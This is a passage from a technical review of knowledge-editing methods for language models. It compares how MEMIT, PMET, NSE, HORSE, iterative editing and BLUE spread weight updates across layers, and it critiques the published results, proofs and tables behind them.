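| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 97.9 | 97.8 | 75.3 | 76.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 97.9 | 97.6 | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 97.3 | 98.0 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.1 | 97.1 | 82.1 | 82.0 |
| Llama 2, ROME | 96.7 | 98.1 | 80.8 | 77.6 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 91.7 | 98.0 | 82.8 | 77.8 |

On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, spreading the update over several layers changed every score by less than one point. Gupta and colleagues conclude that spreading isn't useful for single edits, which already score close to the maximum on one layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* treats MEMIT on a single fact as ROME with the update spread over several layers. The figures support that description for GPT-J, the main model in that study, because the ROME and MEMIT equations give nearly the same result on one layer.

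On Llama 2, by contrast, spreading the edits over a block of layers barely changed the combined score with MEMIT's equation (90.9 on one layer, 90.6 on the block), because a 6.3-point gain in generalisation was offset by a 5.0-point loss in specificity. On paraphrases, the new answer's average probability lead over the old one grew from 58 to 72 points.

Part of this probably comes from MEMIT's soft constraint. On one layer, MEMIT's edits generalised less well than ROME's and disturbed neighbouring facts less, as expected if the layer made only part of the requested change. On the block, where each layer can make up for what earlier layers left undone, the two methods' equations gave almost the same scores. But ROME makes the full change at the edited layer, and spreading its edits still raised its generalisation by 1.4 points and lowered its specificity by 3.2 points. Some of the effect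 on Llama 2 must therefore have another cause, perhaps the move of the target vector from layer 5 to layer 8.

### Large batches

Gupta and colleagues then ran MEMIT's equation on batches of 4 to 10,000 facts. They averaged the scores over several batches of each size, except for the largest, which they ran once.

| Model | Largest batch with high efficacy on one layer | Effect of spreading on efficacy | Effect of spreading on the combined score |
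|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,024 | helps above 1,024 | helps from 256 |
| GPT-J | 4,096 | helps above 4,096 | helps from 256 |
| Llama 2 7B | 256 | no gain | hurts |

On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, spreading the edits over several layers improved the combined score at batch sizes where editing one layer still had high efficacy, so the gain there came mainly from paraphrases, neighbouring facts or both. At larger batch sizes, spreading also improved efficacy.

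Llama 2 had the most to gain from spreading edits over several layers, because its single layer could handle only the smallest batches, yet spreading made its results worse. One possible reason is the position of the block of layers. In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited each layer of Llama 3 8B one at a time, with 1,000 separate facts per layer. Layer 1, the second from the bottom, gave the best results, as it did in Llama 2. Earlier work had recommended layer 5. If layer 1 is the best place to edit Llama 2, the spreading experiment compared a questionable layer with a block of mostly even deeper layers. A block starting at layer 1 might produce different results.

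The GPT-2 XL comparison is the easiest to interpret, because the single layer is also the last layer of the block and the target vector belongs to the same layer in both cases. For GPT-J and Llama 2, spreading also moved the target three layers deeper. (Another version of the paper puts the single layer at the end of the block in all three models, which would remove this difference.)

The preservation constant λ is a further complication. Gupta and colleagues took their Llama 2 settings from earlier studies, but the best λ for a block need not be the best for one layer. Yoon and colleagues varied it while writing 1,024 facts into layer 1 of Llama 3 with MEMIT's equation:

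| λ | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 | 73.5 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 | 50.4 |

With λ at 10,000, near the value MEMIT uses for GPT-J, this layer would look like a poor choice for a large batch. At 50,000, the combined score is 13 points higher. Measuring what extra layers contribute therefore requires tuning λ separately for the single layer and for the block.

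A drop in scores at large batch sizes does not prove that a layer has reached its capacity. Yoon and colleagues wrote 4,096 facts into the same layer of Llama 3 in batches of different sizes. A single batch of 4,096 had the lowest efficacy and generalisation, though it preserved neighbouring facts better, and four batches of 1,024 gave the best balance. Since the layer received the same facts either way, the difference must come from how the equation fits them.

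### MEMIT's five sets of layers

Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT in GPT-J with five different sets of edited MLP layers. Four sets were in the region where causal tracing had found large effects, and one was among late layers with small effects. Sets with more layers did better on all three main scores, and the late set did considerably worse than the others.

Later layers correct the shortfalls of earlier ones, which can explain the gains in efficacy and generalisation. If every layer makes half of its requested change, a block of five still achieves about 75% of the edit. For a single layer to achieve 75% with one fact, ρ would have to rise from 1 to 3, which means cutting λ to a third. Adding layers at a fixed λ therefore has some of the same effect as lowering λ.

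Spreading the edit over several layers also improved specificity, meaning that neighbouring facts were better preserved. This is surprising because lowering λ, which also delivers the edit more fully, reduces specificity. The result is the best evidence in the MEMIT experiments that spreading has a benefit beyond correcting shortfalls. Meng and colleagues proposed that smaller weight changes could be the reason. Disturbances at different layers might also point in different directions and partly cancel, or the larger sets of layers might simply be better placed.

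They take the late set's failure as confirmation that causal tracing matters to MEMIT's performance. The result supports editing early or middle layers over late ones, but any rule that chose early or middle layers would have passed the same test, even one that ignored tracing. Testing a single late set also gives little evidence of where the boundary between suitable and unsuitable layers lies.

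Their account of recall suggests why late layers might do badly. MLPs add information about the subject at its last token, and attention modules in later layers carry it to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A late edit leaves fewer attention modules to do this, but it can still succeed on a single fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* used ROME to edit GPT-J at eight layers spread over the model's full depth, and also at ROME's usual layer, layer 6. At every layer except the last, the new answer gained on average more than 96% of the probability it could gain. This score covers only single edits, tested on the edited prompt, so late edits may still generalise poorly, disturb more neighbouring facts or fail in large batches.

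### Separating number, position and size

Editing several layers instead of one usually changes the average depth of the edit and the total size of the weight change, as well as the number of layers. Other experiments hold some of these factors fixed.

*LSTMem* (2026), a paper on memory systems for language models, tests how the position of the edited layers affects results in Qwen3.5-2B. It writes zsRE facts into one band of layers at a time, keeping the band's width, the number of trainable parameters and the training procedure the same, and finds that the scores depend on the band's depth. A difference in scores between two bands therefore can't be attributed to their number of layers unless the bands are at comparable depths.

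*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of layers. It introduces an editor, MOSE, and compares three versions that write CounterFact facts to Llama 3 8B in successive batches. Editing the layer preset for ROME gave the weakest results. Editing a single layer chosen by MOSE's selection algorithm did better, and editing that layer together with its immediate neighbours did best. The first improvement comes from position alone. The second comes from adding layers around the same centre, so depth is unlikely to explain it, but the extra layers also give the editor more weights to change. The paper presents the poor result at the preset layer as a sign that knowledge is distributed across layers, but the result shows only that the preset layer was a bad choice, since another single layer did better.

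In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested whether the size of weight changes explains their side effects. The study compared 1,000 MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B, made in batches of 100, with random changes matched to the size of each layer's edit. For each of 174 unedited facts, Anand showed the model a passage containing a false answer and measured how strongly it favored that answer over the one it had learned. This preference varied widely across facts in the unedited model. Editing reduced its standard deviation to 62% of the original value, so the model distinguished less between cases where it should rely on what it had learned and cases where it should not. The random changes left the standard deviation at 98%. The size of the weight changes therefore can't account for the damage, which depends on their direction.

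Anand saved MEMIT's weight change for each of the five layers and added these changes back to the original model in different combinations. Adding any one layer's change left the standard deviation at 97% to 103% of its original value. Adding any four reduced it to 79% to 85%, so leaving out one layer undid about half of the effect. Anand concludes that the effect is distributed across the layers and that analyzing one layer at a time would have missed it.

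These figures don't show that editing a single layer is harmless, because each saved change contains only one layer's share of the edit, whereas a single-layer editor would put the whole edit there. The figures could also arise without any special interaction between layers. If the harm grew with the cube of the total contribution, a fifth of the edit would cause about 1% of the harm and four fifths about half, close to what Anand measured. Testing whether spreading the edit itself reduces the damage would require writing the same 1,000 facts into one layer, tuning λ until the edits worked equally well, and repeating the measurement.

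## Square-root shares and repeated passes

One pass of MEMIT leaves part of the edit residual missing, and lowering the preservation constant λ would reduce the gap but preserve less of the model's other knowledge. Some editing methods instead keep the layer-by-layer update and either assign each layer a larger share of the residual or repeat the whole pass.

### Dividing by the square root

*PMET* (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer; Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes MEMIT's divisor to the square root of the number of layers still to be edited, √(L − l + 1). In a block of five layers, it divides the residual by about 2.24, 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1.

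The shares depend on whether the editor remeasures the residual after each layer. PMET's printed formula uses the original weights throughout, so, taken literally, the five shares would add up to 3.23 times the intended change. But Li and colleagues write that PMET follows the same steps as MEMIT, which remeasures the residual before editing each layer.

If the residual is measured again before each layer's update and every layer delivers its full share, the first layer supplies 1/√5 of the residual, or 44.7%, and leaves 55.3%. The second supplies half of that, 27.6%, and leaves the same amount. The third supplies 27.6/√3 = 16.0% and leaves 11.7%. The fourth supplies 11.7/√2 = 8.3%, and the last supplies the remaining 3.4%. The rule puts almost three quarters of the edit into the first two layers.

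The next table repeats the calculation for layers that deliver only part of their shares, again as percentages of the original edit residual.

| Layer in the block | Divisor | Share at 100% delivery | Share at 80% delivery | Share at 50% delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.24 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| Second | 2.00 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 38.8 |
| Third | 1.73 | 16.0 | 22.2 | 33.6 |
| Fourth | 1.41 | 8.3 | 14.7 | 29.3 |
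| Fifth | 1.00 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 26.8 |
| Still missing at the end | | 0.0 | 1.8 | 13.4 |

The even split would leave 5.9% missing at 80% delivery and 24.6% at 50%. To get from 24.6% down to 13.4% with an even split, each layer would have to deliver about 65% of its share instead of 50%, which for a single fact means cutting λ by almost half. (These figures assume the same delivery at every layer. Chen and colleagues measured the real fractions in *DOW-KE*.)

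Li and colleagues chose the square root to "convey more precise information" to the edited layers, and they argue that an even split loses part of the update. They don't derive the square root, and the arithmetic doesn't require it. If the divisor is the number of remaining layers raised to a power p, then p = 1 gives the even split, and p = 0 assigns the whole update to the first layer and leaves only corrections to the others. PMET uses p = 1/2, halfway between the two.

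The rule also makes larger changes than an even split. With perfect delivery, the sum of the squared lengths of the layers' contributions is 55% higher. In PMET's ablation experiments, which removed one component at a time, Li and colleagues found much smaller weight changes under the even split. In the later *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, PMET's first author and colleagues edited only the first and last layers of the block instead of spreading the edits across it.

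### PMET's other change: a separate target for the MLP

MEMIT searches for a state of the residual stream at layer L. PMET searches for two vectors at that layer, one added to the attention output (δᵃ) and one added to the MLP output (δᵐ), and writes only δᵐ into the weights. The rationale is that the stream contains information that the MLP doesn't need to supply. Searching for δᵐ alone sometimes got stuck before the model gave the new answer, so PMET adjusts δᵃ as well.

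Li and colleagues left the attention weights unedited because of an analysis of 1,209 factual statements in GPT-J, in which they compared the hidden states before and after each module. The MLPs changed the hidden states more slowly after layer 15, while the attention modules kept changing them throughout the model. The team concluded that attention mainly stores general patterns for extracting knowledge, which a new fact doesn't alter. When they edited the attention weights too, generalisation after 10,000 edits rose by 0.7 points and specificity fell by 2.8.

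The PMET paper does not discuss one consequence of its joint search. In GPT-J, attention and MLP work in parallel, so later layers receive only the sum δᵃ + δᵐ. If the search starts both vectors at zero and uses the same step size for both, they receive identical gradients and should stay nearly equal until one reaches its length limit. PMET writes only δᵐ, so in that case it would discard about half of the change that produced the new answer.

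The shares in the table come from applying the square-root rule to a gap in the residual stream, which shrinks as earlier layers add their shares, as in MEMIT. PMET has a separate target, the output of the MLP at layer L, which earlier edits change only indirectly, through that MLP's input. If PMET measures the gap there, the gap may shrink much less than in the table's calculation, and the later shares would be larger.

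### How much of PMET's gain comes from the split

Li and colleagues tested the two changes on GPT-J by undoing each one separately. MEMIT's results, where available, come from the same CounterFact test.

| Version | Generalisation, 1,000 edits | Specificity, 1,000 edits | Efficacy, 10,000 edits | Generalisation, 10,000 edits | Specificity, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 96.1 | 80.1 | 99.5 | 92.8 | 71.4 |
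| PMET, search on the MLP only | 96.6 | 79.1 | 98.9 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| PMET, even split | 86.7 | 82.2 | 96.7 | 78.4 | 77.3 |
| MEMIT | | | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

The split matters far more than the joint search. Compared with an even split, the square-root split raised generalisation by 9.4 points at 1,000 edits and 14.4 at 10,000, but lowered specificity by 2.1 and 5.9 points. The joint search slightly lowered generalisation at 1,000 edits and raised it by 3.8 points at 10,000. It raised specificity by 1.0 point at 1,000 edits and lowered it by 0.2 at 10,000.

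With an even split, however, PMET generalises ten points worse than MEMIT, which uses the same split. This is odd, because PMET's λ on GPT-J is 6,000 and MEMIT's is 15,000, so PMET's edits should be stronger. A likely explanation is that PMET discards the attention vector. If so, part of the square root's benefit comes from making up for a loss that PMET introduces. An even split with a search on the MLP only would test this, but the ablation does not include it.

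The differences in λ also weaken the direct comparison with MEMIT. On GPT-NeoX, PMET raised generalisation from 82.2% to 89.4%, while specificity fell by only half a point and fluency fell from 606 to 598. But PMET again used a lower λ (15,000 against 20,000), and its search could change the hidden states by up to 80% of their length, compared with 30% for MEMIT. On zsRE, PMET and MEMIT differed by less than one point on every score.

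### Removing the overlap between neighbouring layers

A 2026 editor called HORSE departs further from MEMIT. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Orthogonal Residual Spread for Precise Massive Editing in Large Language Models*, do not divide one edit residual at all. They use a hypernetwork, an auxiliary network like MEND's, to produce a separate residual for each of the last six layers from that layer's activations and gradients. The approach builds on MALMEN, an earlier editor with a hypernetwork. HORSE then adjusts each layer's residual Rₗ by subtracting the part that lies along the previous layer's residual:

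Rₗ − (⟨Rₗ, Rₗ₋₁⟩ / ‖Rₗ₋₁‖²) Rₗ₋₁

The angle brackets stand for the inner product. The adjusted residual keeps 80% of its length if the two residuals have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and becomes zero if they point in the same direction. In MEMIT, all the shares point towards the same target, and Gu and colleagues regard such overlap as redundant. The formula doesn't remove all overlap, because it compares Rₗ with the previous layer's original residual rather than the adjusted one that HORSE applies there.

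After 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama 2, HORSE had clearly better scores than MEMIT, but the orthogonal rule accounted for little of the difference.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 59.6 | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| MALMEN | 90.1 | 82.9 | 45.8 |
| HORSE without the orthogonal rule | 88.7 | 85.8 | 58.0 |
| HORSE | 90.3 | 86.3 | 60.2 |

The rule added 1.5 points of efficacy, 0.5 of generalisation and 2.2 of specificity. HORSE beat MALMEN by 14.4 points in specificity, so most of that lead must come from other changes, such as the way HORSE trains its hypernetwork. Without that training, efficacy fell to 37.2%.

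On CounterFact, HORSE did much better than MEMIT on all three scores with Llama 2. With GPT-J, its efficacy and generalisation were within about a point of MEMIT's, but its specificity was 53.0% against 11.6%. After the zsRE edits, Llama 2 scored 80.3 on a paraphrase-recognition test with HORSE and 34.7 with MALMEN, compared with 81.5 before editing. The version of MMLU used is a poor measure of damage to general ability, because the unedited model scored only 13.9 and MEMIT's edits raised that to 21.8.

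These experiments also can't settle whether HORSE's rule is better than the square root, because their PMET baseline probably used unsuitable settings. PMET's efficacy was 22.6% on GPT-J after 8,000 zsRE edits. In the PMET paper's own tests, it reached 96.9% after 10,000 edits, and even the unedited model scored above 22.6%.

### Why one pass falls short

PMET assigns each layer a larger share in a single pass. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced NSE, which edits long sequences of batches and instead repeats the pass for the facts that need it. The paper also gives a derivation showing why one pass of the even split often fails to reach the target.

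Let d be the gap z − h_L before an update, and n the number of layers still to be edited. Suppose the current layer adds exactly d/n to the residual stream. The new gap is then

[(n − 1)/n] d − (the change in the outputs of later attention modules and MLPs up to layer L)

The first term is what we would expect from the even split. The second appears because the later modules now receive a different input. Jiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to how the later modules respond to this input and to errors in fitting each layer's share.

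At the end of a pass, the remaining error is the last layer's own shortfall, because the measurement before the last update already includes the later modules' response to earlier updates, and the MLP at layer L adds its output directly to h_L. Earlier errors can still enlarge the gap that the last layer has to close.

A second pass starts from this smaller gap. In the simplified example with five layers and 50% delivery, one pass leaves 24.6% of the edit missing, two leave 6.1% and three leave 1.5%.

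Repetition also changes the equation that the editor is in effect solving. Consider one fact and one layer, with z and the preservation matrix C held fixed. Each pass multiplies the gap by 1/(1 + ρ), so the successive weight changes are Δ, Δ/(1 + ρ), Δ/(1 + ρ)² and so on. Their sum is

Δ (1 + ρ)/ρ

which is exactly ROME's update. For a batch, the same argument leads to EMMET's hard-constraint solution, provided that the matrix KᵀC⁻¹K has an inverse. Repeated passes thus gradually turn MEMIT's soft constraint into a hard one. The preservation term still determines which of the exact solutions the editor approaches, but it no longer holds the edit back.

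For a single fact in one layer, repeating the pass has the same effect as lowering λ. At ρ = 1, two passes produce the same weights as one pass with a third of the original λ. Repetition has a clearer advantage when the editor applies it only to some facts, because a lower λ would strengthen every edit in the batch, including those that already succeeded.

### NSE: re-editing only the facts that failed

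After each pass over the block, NSE computes the squared distance ‖z − h_L‖² for every fact in the batch and counts a fact as edited if its distance is below a threshold α. It then edits the whole block again using only the remaining facts, and repeats this until none remain or it reaches a limit on the number of passes. Jiang and colleagues set α to 35 for GPT-2 XL, 15 for GPT-J and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B.

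NSE also sets an upper bound on the squared distance, at 150, 100 and 50 for the three models. It leaves facts beyond this bound unedited, because forcing them in might damage the model. The procedure therefore helps only facts that narrowly miss the target.

Unlike this description, the published pseudocode repeats the update at one layer before moving to the next, which would concentrate the edit at the start of the block. If each update had exactly its intended effect, a first layer with a divisor of five would remove a fifth of the remaining gap each time, so ten repetitions would leave only 11% of the original gap for the other four layers.

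Jiang and colleagues measured a small benefit from re-editing when they wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100 and compared NSE with a version that made one pass per batch.

| Model | Version | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | One pass | 95.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 | 5.46 |
| Llama 3 8B | Repeated | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 | 6.23 |
| GPT-2 XL | One pass | 95.8 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 2.40 |
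| GPT-2 XL | Repeated | 96.8 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 3.21 |
| GPT-J | One pass | 98.7 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 4.63 |
| GPT-J | Repeated | 99.6 | 91.9 | 79.0 | 5.51 |

Repeated passes added at most about one point of efficacy and about 1.5 points of generalisation, without reducing specificity. Few facts probably needed a second pass, since one pass achieved more than 95% efficacy. NSE's specificity depends much more on a different component, which always uses the model's original weights to search for target vectors, rather than the weights left by earlier batches. Without this component, specificity fell by 11 points on Llama 3, 10 on GPT-2 XL and 5 on GPT-J, while generalisation rose, by almost 13 points on Llama 3.

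### Repeating the search as well as the spread

Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, call a failed edit UnderEdit and an unwanted change to a neighbouring fact OverEdit. If an edit is meant to change the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda, UnderEdit means the model still answers "Apple" for the iPad, and OverEdit means it now answers "Honda" for the iPhone 11.

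The iterative method repeats the procedure for the whole batch. Each pass uses the current weights to find new target vectors, then spreads the new residuals over the block of layers. This could help if the first search found a poor target or if the weight update failed to reach a good one.

Baghel and colleagues decide when to stop by comparing the model's perplexity with the target vectors inserted by hand to its perplexity with the new weights alone. Perplexity here is the average, over all facts, of 1 divided by the probability of the new answer, so a value of 1 means certainty. They stop when the two perplexities differ by no more than 1. In a batch of 1,000 facts, a single new answer with a probability well below 0.1% is enough to keep the process going.

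These figures also show whether edits fail in the search for target vectors or in the weight updates. In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT's first target vectors had a perplexity of 1.04, but the edited model's was 11,361, so the targets were good but the weight updates did not reproduce them. After four passes, the edited model's perplexity was 1.49. With PMET, the targets themselves had a perplexity of 12,599 in the first pass, so the joint search had failed for some facts. Later searches lowered this to 1.3.

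Baghel and colleagues edited 1,000 CounterFact facts at a time and averaged the results over three separate sets. The scores below are stricter than CounterFact's usual ones because the right answer must be the model's top prediction. Specificity is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model keeps its original answer. The second row for each pair gives the pass at which the stopping rule ended editing, except for MEMIT on Llama 2, which never met the rule.

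| Model and method | Passes | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 1 | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4 | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 1 | 21.7 | 3.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PMET | 10 | 99.3 | 24.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1 | 99.0 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 2 | 99.3 | 80.7 | 66.3 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 1 | 98.0 | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| GPT-J, PMET | 3 | 99.0 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
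| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 1 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 2 | 14.3 | 9.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 1 | 94.3 | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 2 | 95.3 | 70.0 | 75.3 |

PMET's first pass on GPT-2 XL shows the risk of relying on the square root alone. Larger shares did not help when the search produced poor targets, and specificity was high mostly because few edits took hold.

### What repetition costs

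Repeated passes lowered specificity by 6 points with MEMIT and 16 with PMET where the first pass had left many edits unfinished, but by only 0 to 3 points where nearly all edits had already succeeded. Most of the benefit came early. For MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, the second pass accounted for 19.7 of the 20.7 points gained in efficacy and 4.7 of the 6.3 points lost in specificity. The third and fourth passes added one point of efficacy and two of generalisation, and lowered specificity by another 1.7 points.

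The gain in edit success from repeated passes isn't always worth the loss of specificity. On zsRE, three passes of MEMIT raised GPT-2 XL's efficacy from 69.0% to 100% and its generalisation from 58.7% to 88.0%, but specificity fell from 32.3% to 23.3% and the combined score fell from 48.3 to 46.7. The stopping rule depends only on the edited facts, so passes can continue even when they do too much damage to neighbouring facts.

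Llama 2 collapsed after a second pass of MEMIT. Efficacy fell from 91.7% to 14.3%, and the model's perplexity on 50 ordinary texts rose from 42 to about 9,400. Efficacy would still have been 79% under CounterFact's usual measure, which compares two answers. The damage had begun in the first pass, which left specificity at 29.3%. Baghel and colleagues suggest that MEMIT's updates are less precise than PMET's and that Llama 2 is more fragile than the GPT models, but did not test either explanation.

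Their remedy for OverEdit, neighbour-assisted editing, adds a term to the loss used to find the target vector. The term rewards a neighbouring fact's correct answer while the trial vector δ is present, so the search must find a δ that produces "Honda" for the iPad but still allows "Apple" for the iPhone 11. Such a vector should do less damage when part of it reaches the neighbour through a similar key.

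The method needs at least two neighbours per fact, one for the search and one for the test, and the unedited model must answer both correctly. On the 739 CounterFact facts that met this condition for GPT-2 XL, the extra term raised MEMIT's specificity after four passes from 52% to 86%. Efficacy stayed at 99%, and generalisation fell from 38% to 36%. On GPT-J, with 960 facts and two passes, specificity rose from 63% to 81% and generalisation fell from 79% to 75%.

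Adding the neighbour term to PMET raised specificity by 18 points on GPT-2 XL and 15 on GPT-J, but it made the edits fail on Llama 2. On that model, ordinary PMET met the stopping rule after three passes, with 96% efficacy and 70% specificity. The neighbour-assisted version had not met it after ten passes, when efficacy was 62%, specificity was 26%, and perplexity on ordinary text had risen from 31 to 1,414.

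## BLUE: editing only the first and last layers of the block

PMET and NSE still divide one edit residual among the layers of the block. Li, who had earlier devised PMET, and colleagues abandoned this division in a 2025 paper. Their method, BLUE (Boundary Layer UpdatE), edits only the first and last critical layers and gives each its own target vector.

BLUE is an add-on to existing editors. Li and colleagues combined it with MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE and RECT. The last two alter the weight change that MEMIT computes. PRUNE removes unusually large components from the change, and RECT keeps only the entries that are largest relative to the original weights.

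### The case against dividing the residual

Li and colleagues examined the even split with the first 200 CounterFact facts and three models: Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They first measured how much each layer's share contributes to the new answer. They left the weights unchanged, so that the shortfall of the weight update would not affect the measurement, and added layer l's share, δ/(L − l + 1), to the output of that layer's MLP. Here δ is the edit residual found at the last critical layer, L. The contribution score is the resulting rise in the probability of the new answer. For comparison, they also searched for a separate residual at each layer and added it to that layer's MLP output.

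With the distributed shares, only the last layer scored close to 1. Every earlier layer scored below 0.7, with scores falling with distance from the last layer, and the first layer scored below 0.1 in all three models. The directly computed residuals scored close to 1 at every layer. Li and colleagues also found that the cosine similarity between the MLP outputs produced by the two kinds of residual fell with distance from the last layer.

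Next, they wrote the facts into one layer at a time. On average, directly computed residuals gave more than three times the efficacy and more than twice the generalisation of distributed shares. Both kept specificity and fluency close to the unedited model's.

A final experiment gave every critical layer its own target, working from shallow to deep and updating each layer before searching for the next layer's target. It measured how many gradient steps each search needed to bring the loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% for the new answer.

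| Model and layers | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 13 to 17 | 16.37 | 8.43 | 1.71 | 0.32 | 0.10 | |
| GPT-J, 3 to 8 | 10.47 | 1.68 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4 to 8 | 25.00 | 11.10 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | |

After two updates, the third layer needed fewer than two steps in every model, and Li and colleagues conclude that two layers are enough. On GPT-J, one layer was almost enough. The experiment supports the two-layer conclusion for the edited prompt, but the loss doesn't cover paraphrases or neighbouring facts. The two layers that contributed most to the edit were also adjacent (4 and 5 in Llama 3), whereas BLUE edits layers 4 and 8.

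The number of layers needed also depends on the preservation constant λ. In this experiment, each layer's update targets the whole missing change, so the next search mainly makes up for the previous layer's shortfall. A higher λ would increase the shortfall and probably require more layers.

### Testing one share on its own

MEMIT gives the first of five layers a fifth of the edit because the other four supply the rest. A single share should therefore do little on its own, even if the division works perfectly. The contribution scores and the single-layer edits both test one share at a time, so they can't show that the shares fail when combined.

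The layers also received unequal shares of the residual, because Li and colleagues measured it only once, whereas MEMIT measures it repeatedly. In a five-layer block, the shares were 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%. The last layer's full share helps explain why only that layer scored close to 1.

An invented example shows how steeply the scores should fall for this reason alone. It assumes that the new answer has a probability of 0.1% before the edit and 99% with the full residual, that the answer's log-odds rise in proportion to the amount inserted, and that a vector has the same effect at every layer.

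| Layer in the block | Part of the residual inserted | Probability of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1.0% |
| Second | 25% | 1.7% |
| Third | 33% | 4.4% |
| Fourth | 50% | 23.9% |
| Fifth | 100% | 99.0% |

These figures have the same pattern as the measured scores, although distance has no effect in the example. An experimenter could separate the effect of distance from that of size by inserting the whole residual δ at each layer in turn, and could test the division itself by inserting all the shares in a single run. Li and colleagues report neither experiment.

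The size of a residual also affects the cosine similarities, because the comparison uses complete MLP outputs. A small share of the residual leaves the output close to its original value, while a full residual moves it further, so the similarity can fall even if both residuals point in the same direction. A difference in direction may also be harmless, because a vector inserted at layer 4 passes through four more layers before it reaches the end of the block, so the best vector at layer 4 need not resemble the best one at layer 8.

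A better argument for BLUE doesn't depend on these scores. MEMIT computes the change needed at layer 8 and adds a share of it at layer 4, but the attention modules and MLPs in between may weaken that share or change its direction. BLUE's search at layer 4 computes gradients through those modules, so its target accounts for their effect.

### A bound on the error of the weight change

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Let Δₗ be the weight change that the even split produces at layer l, and Δₗ* the change that a directly computed residual Rₗ* would produce there. With Q = Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, their theorem states

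‖Δₗ* − Δₗ‖ ≤ (‖Rₗ* − R_L‖ + (L − l)‖R_L‖) ‖Q‖

Here the double bars stand for the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound contains a term proportional to L − l, the distance over which the editor distributes the residual. But the next-to-last line of the proof has (L − l)/(L − l + 1) in place of L − l. This factor is always below 1, and in a block of five layers it is 0.8 at the first layer and 0.5 at the fourth. The final step replaces it with the larger number L − l, which is 4 at the first layer and 1 at the fourth. This replacement is valid for an upper bound, but it is the only source of the linear growth.

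In Li and colleagues' measurements, the other term, ‖Rₗ* − R_L‖, does grow with distance, as residuals found by searching at earlier layers differ more from the one at the last layer. This result is empirical and does not follow from the theorem.

The definition of the error is a more basic problem. The "exact" weight change Δₗ* makes the whole edit at one layer, while the even split is meant to make only part of it there. Suppose the directly computed residual were the same vector at all five layers, and each layer added its share without loss. MEMIT would then reach the target exactly, but its error at the first layer would be 80% of the full weight change. Applying the "exact" change at all five layers would produce five times the intended edit. BLUE computes its residuals directly, so its error is zero by definition.

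Li and colleagues acknowledge that a growing upper bound doesn't imply a growing error. They defend the bound as a worst case that helps choose which layers to update.

For sequential batches, they replace Q with a version that includes the stored keys Kₚ of earlier edits:

Q′ = Kᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

They argue that the error grows as edits accumulate because KₚKₚᵀ grows. However, KₚKₚᵀ is inside an inverse, so its growth usually makes Q smaller. For example, if every matrix is a single number, with a key of 2 and C = 1, then Q is 2/5 = 0.4. Stored keys that add 5 to the bracket reduce it to 2/10 = 0.2. With full matrices, ‖Q′‖ can rise in special cases, but stored keys never increase the fraction of a requested change that a layer delivers to a single new fact. If the residuals stay the same size, the bound should usually shrink as edits accumulate.

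The claim about batch size has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues state that both ‖R‖ and ‖Q‖ grow with the number of facts in a batch. A larger batch can't reduce ‖R‖ if the residuals of the existing facts stay the same, but it can reduce ‖Q‖. In the single-number example, ten facts with the same key would lower ‖Q‖ from 0.4 to about 0.15.

To validate these results, Li and colleagues edited Llama 3 with batches of 500 to 10,000 facts, and separately with sequences of 100 to 5,000 single edits. BLUE's lead over ordinary MEMIT and AlphaEdit in efficacy and generalisation tended to grow with the number of edits. In the sequences, its lead in specificity and consistency showed no such trend. These experiments compare the performance of edited models, not the error in their weights. A direct test would compute both weight changes for the same layer and take the difference.

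### A separate target at each boundary layer

BLUE replaces the division with two complete edits. It searches for a target vector at the first critical layer and uses the whole residual there in the editor's usual formula. It then does the same at the last critical layer and leaves the layers in between unchanged. If BLUE searches in the same order as in the step-count experiment, the second search starts from a model that already contains the first update, so it only has to find the change that the first update didn't achieve.

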